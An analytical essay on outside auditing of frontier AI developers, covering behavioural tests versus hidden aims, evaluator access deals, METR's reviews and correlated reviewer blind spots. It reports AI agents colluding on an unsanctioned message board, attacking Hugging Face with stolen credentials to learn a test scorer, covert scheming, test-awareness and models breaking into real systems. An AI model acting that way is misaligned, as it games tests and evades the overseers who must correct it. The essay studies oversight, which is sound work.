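Suppose a developer says it removed papers about toxins from its training data. An AAL-1 auditor might read the developer's description of the filtering and test the finished model. At AAL-2, the auditor might also search samples of the data and interview the engineers who filtered it. AAL-4 would require proof that the data the auditor sees is the data the developer used.

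Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and details of how computing power is allocated, in proportion to the audit's scope and level. They also want each conclusion to include its assumptions and lapse automatically if one of them fails. This would have helped with DeepMind's safety case, which had no expiry date.

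Even AAL-4, which would rule out deception by the company, would not make a model safe, because an honest company and a careful auditor can both misunderstand it. Several contributors to the proposal have an interest in demand for such assessments because they work for organisations that perform them, including METR and Apollo Research. That doesn't count much against the scale, which makes it easier to see when an auditor has relied on the company's word.

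### Can tests of behaviour rule out hidden aims?

Outside testers have mostly studied what models do. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests provide the wrong kind of evidence for the most serious claims. Laws and official guidance increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden aims, will not escape human control and cannot cause a catastrophe. Because tests record only outputs, reviewers cannot use them to distinguish a model with no hidden aim from one that conceals its aim whenever someone tests it.

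If a model with hidden aims never gives itself away in tests, the ratio used earlier for weighing evidence is 1, so someone who was 50% confident beforehand that the model had no hidden aims should still be 50% confident after a thousand clean results. A real model might give itself away, though. If it did so in 1% of tests, and the tests were independent, it would pass 300 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 clean results would raise confidence from 50% to about 95%. If it gave itself away only once in 10,000 tests, the same results would raise confidence to just 51%. The value of behavioural testing therefore depends on how often a model with hidden aims would give itself away, which nobody knows for a frontier model.

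The slip rate probably falls as models get better at recognising tests. Working with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, OpenAI trained two models to reason about rules against scheming before they acted. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But OpenAI acknowledged that the models' growing awareness of tests might have affected the results, so some of the improvement may occur only when the models think they are being observed.

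Behavioural tests are more useful for comparisons. In its July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, listed in *Scheming research*, Apollo Research compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions. This can show whether a new model schemes more often than an old one on the same tests, but not that either model has no hidden aims. Anthropic similarly warned in its November post, which Ryan quotes, that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

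Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it, though the claim may still be true. They define an "audit gap" as the difference between the access that a law's evidence depends on and the access that outside reviewers can normally get. All seven governance frameworks that they examined most closely, including EU and Californian law, had this gap for at least one claim. The ratings depend on their own judgement. Their benchmark was access agreements from 2024 and 2025, which predate any developer giving outside reviewers employee-like access.

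They accept that behavioural evidence is often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on a specific capability or on demographic bias. Their argument is weaker where it treats catastrophic capability like a hidden aim. Training a copy of the model to do its best, as in the toxin example, makes a low score more informative, but there is no equally direct way to make a model reveal a hidden aim.

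Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside the model to check for hidden aims. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether an answer is deceptive. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If deception were rare, most flagged answers would still be honest. Among 100,000 answers of which 100 are deceptive, such a probe would flag at most 99 deceptive answers and about 1,000 honest ones. This would narrow a reviewer's search, but the reviewer would have to investigate each flagged answer. A probe trained on known examples of deception might also miss an unfamiliar kind.

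They also cite a blind game in which teams searched for hidden objectives. Teams with tools for studying a model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. This is good evidence for deeper access, though it does not separate the benefit of the tools from that of the data. Seth and Sankarapu agree that methods for studying internals are too immature to replace behavioural tests. They propose limiting the legal weight of behavioural evidence. They also propose that the access developers already give voluntarily should include probes, experiments on internal activity, and comparisons of a model before and after training.

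An assessment that Apollo Research has agreed to carry out at OpenAI combines several kinds of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will check:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke the model do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
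4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

A scheming model would have to acquire its aim without an obvious incentive, hide it during difficult tests and leave no trace in the logs of its everyday work, which is much harder than passing a test. But the four claims are not independent. If the model can plan without writing anything overseers can read, the fourth claim fails, and clean tests and logs become much weaker evidence for the second and third. Another limitation is that the records come from OpenAI.

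For some models and settings, combined evidence might reduce the remaining doubts enough for a decision-maker to accept them. Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioural tests alone cannot reduce them enough when a hidden aim could cause a catastrophe.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent organisations evaluate early versions of its models before release. In the embedded programmes of 2026, reviewers also see code, training records and internal documents. OpenAI tried this in July and August with one researcher each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI later said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the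 reviewers had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations, those in the middle tier get more information, and those in the highest have employee-like access. Six METR staff are in the highest tier. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

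In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce (an AI research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of models). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

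The table compares the main terms. Dashes mark terms missing from the public accounts used here.

| Arrangement | Scope | Staff contact | Duration | Publication rights | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot: METR and Redwood | Internal monitoring system | Some technical staff | 21 July to 11 August | Broad summary only | OpenAI could redact; reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions |
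| Anthropic, lowest tier: SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | – | One review at a time | Anthropic must approve | – |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | – | – | No approval needed | Allowed, but evaluators can challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic, highest tier: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Staff may share information as with a colleague, with some exceptions | Ongoing | Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can challenge them publicly |
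| OpenAI: Apollo | Covert subversion by models, and its detection | Pre-approved staff; others after Apollo involves OpenAI | Four months | Two reports | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a separate test of monitoring planned | – | – | After OpenAI redacts | Confidential material |
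| OpenAI: Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Pre-approved researchers | – | After OpenAI redacts | Confidential material |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | – | – | Some findings public; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential material |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic set for outside evaluators: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The lowest tier of access, which SecureBio has, does not meet the last condition because SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review. METR has much more freedom to publish. Anthropic can require it to redact information, but METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was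 justified, as long as it does not reveal the information.

METR's team at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Withholding architectural details could affect a safety review, since a model's design may determine how much of its reasoning overseers can read. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the need is great enough.

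Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, Anthropic chooses who examines it. Staffing also differs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because reading its internal material would take most of their time. Suzu Labs works in security, not AI evaluation, but the concern is reasonable because six people can investigate only a few claims thoroughly, and a safety case may contain dozens.

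### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers think that the November agreements fall well short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An assessor who sees only approved material mostly learns about problems that OpenAI already had in mind, not the ones an employee might hear about by chance from a colleague or in a chat channel.

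Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a broader criticism. It reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property. METR's assessment is narrower than the one it had proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR had said that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. (The parent organisation of Mother Jones has sued OpenAI.)

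OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

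The critics are right that the programme does not provide the employee-like access OpenAI promised, since an employee does not need special permission to talk to most colleagues. OpenAI's reply gives a reasonable explanation for starting small, but it does not show that the access is employee-like. The agreements may still be good enough for some of their stated purposes. For its first stage, Apollo gets selected training data, saved versions of models, monitoring records and conversations with researchers, which fits its four claims fairly well. It can also publish the questions it could not assess. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the work itself but also concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

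### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors who are allowed to interview staff may still learn little if the staff are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during an investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

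The researchers say that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believes he was really dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denies sharing intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) cites the researchers' open letter, which says he took care to remove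 sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It also says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged misconduct included sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went beyond that.

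OpenAI has not described the conduct publicly, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and dismissed employees have an interest in defending their own version. But the effect on other staff does not depend entirely on who is right. An employee who knows only that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact over how he handled information may decide it is safest to say very little. The three researchers report that former colleagues are already afraid, which is plausible, but nobody has published a survey or other independent evidence of it.

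OpenAI's rules for Apollo could make this worse. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so that employee cannot raise a complaint about management in confidence. Anthropic instead tells its employees that, apart from the excluded categories, they may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, which gives them a clearer idea of what they can safely say. METR's October proposal, which CNA reports, called for private interviews with staff. These would protect employees better than a general assurance that the company welcomes debate.

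### How to check secret evidence

Developers worry that evaluators will take their secrets to competitors or let them be stolen. Theft is a realistic concern, since the evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Several methods let reviewers check secret evidence while reducing these risks, but each leaves something unverified.

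In on-site work, reviewers use the developer's computers in its building. During OpenAI's summer pilot, staff accompanied the two researchers, and their devices never left the premises. These restrictions make it difficult to copy files, but they don't show that the files are complete. On-site work can also leave reviewers too little time. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident initially had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

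Under controlled disclosure, developers limit who sees which material. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's team at Anthropic works under a similar restriction, and METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. Reviewers can also use a secure computing enclave, where their program runs on confidential data and returns only agreed results. The public then has to trust the few people who saw the evidence, or the program that analysed it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Such summaries could be unreliable. In the Hugging Face investigation, one of the researchers found that the agents' analyses often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident.

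A company can formally confirm private information in a written attestation. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks, Apollo could publish this once OpenAI confirmed it in writing or Apollo found the gap in the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. An attestation puts the company on record and makes a later contradiction more embarrassing, but it does not show that the statement is true. A refusal is hard to interpret, because the engineer may be mistaken or the information may be too sensitive to release.

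Cryptography can help verify that the model a reviewer tested is the one the developer says it is. Before the review, the developer publishes a hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and a secret random value. In practice, nobody can find different weights that produce the same hash, so the developer cannot later swap models without detection.

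To link an output to those weights, the developer can produce a zero-knowledge proof. Let W be the weights, s the secret value, c the published hash, x the prompt, r the random numbers that the model uses in choosing its words, and y the answer. The proof establishes that the developer knows some W and s for which both of these hold:

- hash(W, s) = c
- model(W, x, r) = y

A zero-knowledge proof can show a reviewer that the model the developer committed to produced a given answer, without revealing anything else about the weights. For a large model, generating this proof takes far more computing power than producing the answer. Running the model on secure hardware that signs a record of the software and weights it used takes less computation, but the reviewer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering.

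Neither method shows that the answer is safe or that the model would behave well on another prompt. They also don't show that customers get the same model, unless the developer provides proofs for the answers customers receive. Those proofs would also have to cover the filters, tools and instructions around the model, because the developer could change these without changing the model's weights.

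## What have reviews inside AI companies found?

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had only public documents. METR has received confidential evidence from Anthropic, and its *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Published | Question | Non-public material | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Could Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage? | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, written answers, calls with staff | Could check for confidential information; changed nothing |
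| March 2026 | Could Opus 4.6 do so? | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | Veto and redaction; METR reworded one passage |
| May 2026 | Could Opus 4.6 or a weaker model cause a catastrophe by automating research? | Survey questions, monitoring results, internal review | Veto and redaction; redacted nothing |
| October 2026 | How great is the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings? | Internal version of the report | Veto and redaction; redacted nothing |
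| November 2026 | How great was the risk from automated research with the models of 15 July? | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Redaction, which METR could disclose |

Anthropic had already released Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6 when METR reviewed the reasoning in the reports on them.

### Anthropic's pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. It concludes that the risk of the models it covers taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not entirely negligible. It argues that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

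A small team at METR worked on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) from 20 August to late October. The team asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability or penalised the model for reasoning about scheming or deception in its chain of thought. METR then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR managed only one interview. The team noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one employee can know only part of what a company does.

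The checklist also led to a correction. Training that punishes a model for writing down a bad intention may teach it to stop writing the intention down without removing it, which would falsely reassure staff who read its written reasoning, or chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Its staff looked again only because METR asked for details. They found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and Anthropic revised parts of its report.

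METR accepted the overall conclusion and agreed that each of the nine routes to sabotage in the report added little risk. Its main disagreement was with Anthropic's view that Opus 4 was very unlikely to be able to hide a bad motive without working out how in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might learn during training not to mention such a motive, without having to plan the concealment. A model might also learn to recognise tests in the same way, which would make good results on alignment tests less informative.

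METR also thought Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. Users could easily trick the model into breaking its rules, but METR gave this almost no weight as evidence that the model was unreliable, because a model that is easy to trick may still be good at complex work.

METR still considered the risk low because of Opus 4's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models. The first reason gets weaker as models improve. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues, but some in the published version were new.

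### One staff survey, two reviews

By February 2026, Anthropic's models scored so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show what Opus 4.6 was unable to do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the model could not automate AI research. METR examined this survey twice, first in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and then in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

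The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Of the 16 employees who answered, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and later reported that none of the 16 believed it.

In March, METR objected that the follow-up might have pressured people to change their answers, but it accepted that all five had changed them. During the May review, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. By then METR had also seen summaries of the follow-up conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

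The wording of the survey was a bigger problem than the missing answer. The lowest probability option was "<50% chance", so the result would have been the same if all 15 employees had put the chance at 40%. Yet Anthropic was using the result to support a claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

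METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. A pre-release reviewer could run evaluations but would not have months of public use to consider. METR's agreement in May is therefore not evidence that the report would have justified releasing the model in February.

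The March review dealt mainly with sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In METR's own measurements, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in 5, though the set-ups differed.

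Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments, which tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

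### The August 2026 risk report

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

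METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

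At the same time, METR published a separate report on how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the company's heavy redactions to that report make it "harder for others to check METR's work". He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

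### Four companies at once

For the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR did its own risk assessment instead of reviewing a developer's. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could intentionally cause harm there. Agents are models that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

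METR tested the companies' internal models and studied non-public information about how staff used them. It organised its findings around means, motive and opportunity: what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether the company's arrangements would let them. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the release of non-public evidence, according to METR's explanation as reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

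METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR did not report that the agents had started one.

In the same report, METR calls its own assessment the most rigorous of its kind. The scope was unusual because METR could study models and monitoring together at four companies, whereas a safety case for one model might not cover how well a company supervises all the agents it uses. But the agents were already in use inside those companies, so this was not a check before internal deployment either.

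### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and the outside investigation followed. That investigation is the best-documented example of how little a small team can check in a short visit, though it was not a pre-deployment review.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out the investigation, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for other ways to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's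 automatic scorer worked.

The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. During the first two, they worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to study a much broader one, which brought the total to about 1,300. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a project until the third visit, when they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

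The investigation covered seven agreed questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned fixes would work. METR had acknowledged in July that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

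OpenAI could redact non-public information and commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it considered how its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it also shows that a reviewer who depends on invitations has a reason to be gentle, even when, as here, it is unpaid.

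### Using AI to review AI

Many of the records were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if each had been only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one and 65,000 hours for all 1,300, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the investigators could process per minute to ten times its original level.

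The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to check, it said the original account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it.

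GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the analysis, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice it lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have detected this. Similarly, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists in its contents a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review may find mistakes, but Claude's approval would be worth very little if Claude were misaligned.

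Despite these problems, METR said the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. How far to trust the results depends on the kind of finding. A person can check a suspicious message found by an AI analyst by reading it in context, so the analyst's unreliability matters less. But to be sure the analyst missed nothing, a person would have to repeat the search.

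If people carefully read 100 randomly chosen records that AI had cleared and found no problem, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the cleared records contain one (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But 3% of 1,300 records is 39, and a single one might matter. The investigators instead took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace them back to the agents that had written them. They estimated that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the message board's activity. This was good evidence that they had most of the relevant records, but not that the AI analysts had understood them.

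Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the search relied on AI agents, found three incidents and missed a set of records that contained a fourth. The company later scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

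### Which problems did outsiders find?

| Problem | Who found it | What outsiders contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Training may have put more pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning than Anthropic first said | Anthropic | METR asked for details |
| Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as "unlikely" | METR, using details from Anthropic | Identified the error |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring had unknown weaknesses | Outside testers | Found them by attacking the systems |
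| Claude had broken into a fourth real system | Anthropic | Anthropic was preparing records for METR |
| Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover some contractor chats | Anthropic disclosed it | None reported; outside the scope of METR's spring review |

Outsiders made their clearest discoveries by attacking monitoring systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reports finding a number of new vulnerabilities in a three-week exercise at OpenAI. In its reviews of written reports, METR mostly found weak arguments and missing evidence. These flaws matter in a safety case, but they don't show that a safeguard fails. METR largely confirmed Anthropic's conclusion about the overall level of risk.

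Preparing for outside review can also uncover incidents before the reviewers have read anything. Anthropic found the fourth break-in while assembling records to share with METR. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed the sabotage report on that model in March, it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The break-in happened during testing, so it does not contradict that public record, but it shows that a lack of known incidents is weak evidence unless somebody has searched for them properly. METR had advised Anthropic in October 2025 to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents.

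The contractor chats show how much the scope of a review matters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran them without its bioweapon filters from May 2025 until April 2026. METR was reviewing the February risk report during the last weeks of this period, but it did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it would be unfair to say that it missed the problem. But a reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the report might have assumed that an outside reviewer had checked those sections.

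Readers can't tell from the published reviews how many problems Anthropic's staff and METR each missed. The lists of issues mix possible safety failures with complaints about wording, and developers fix some problems before a review comes out. METR had also seen drafts by Anthropic's internal reviewers, so an objection in METR's published review may not have been new to the company. Confidentiality can hide further findings, as it did in OpenAI's summer pilot. A flaw that both the company and METR missed would not appear in either side's documents, just as the January break-in didn't until August.

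## Do more checkers find more problems?

Published reviews cannot show how many flaws get through, but arithmetic can show what that number depends on. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful developer finds 70% of the serious flaws in its safety case, a third party finds 50% and a regulator finds 30%. A flaw gets through only if all three miss it.

If the misses are independent, one reviewer missing a flaw doesn't change the chance that another will miss it. The chance that all three miss it is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.105, so 10.5% of flaws escape, compared with 30% when the developer checks alone.

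Now suppose that 20% of the flaws are invisible to all three, perhaps because they all trust the same test questions. If their individual rates stay the same, everything they find must come from the other 80%:

- The developer finds 0.70 / 0.80 = 87.5% of the visible flaws and misses 12.5%.
- The third party finds 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5% and misses 37.5%.
- The regulator finds 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5% and misses 62.5%.
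- All three miss 0.125 × 0.375 × 0.625 ≈ 2.9% of the visible flaws, which is about 2.3% of all flaws.
- With the invisible 20% added, about 22.3% escape.

Each reviewer's record looks the same as before, but more than twice as many flaws get through. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot could never reduce the share of missed flaws below 20%.

Reviewers may also check less carefully because they expect others to find the problems. If their detection rates fall to 40%, 30% and 10%, together they miss 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 37.8% of flaws, more than the careful developer would miss alone.

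| Who checks | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|
| A careful developer alone | 30% |
| All three, with independent misses | 10.5% |
| All three, with 20% of flaws invisible to everyone | 22.3% |
| All three, each relaxing | 37.8% |
| All three, each relaxing, with 20% invisible | 41.9% |

Three reviewers do worse than one only if their effort falls a lot. If all three rates fell by the same proportion and the misses were independent, three reviewers would break even with one after a drop of about 35%, to roughly 45%, 32% and 19%.

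Each checker's detection rate alone is a poor guide to how many flaws all of them will miss. For example, a developer might find 70% of the flaws while two outside checkers find 50% and 30%. No flaws would escape if the outside checkers together found everything the developer missed, but 30% would escape if they found only flaws the developer had already found.

### Do separate reviewers make the same mistakes?

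The best-known experiment on this question comes from software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

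Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a small anti-missile program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. The program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

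Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 127 such cases, given their individual failure rates. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. All the shared faults in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

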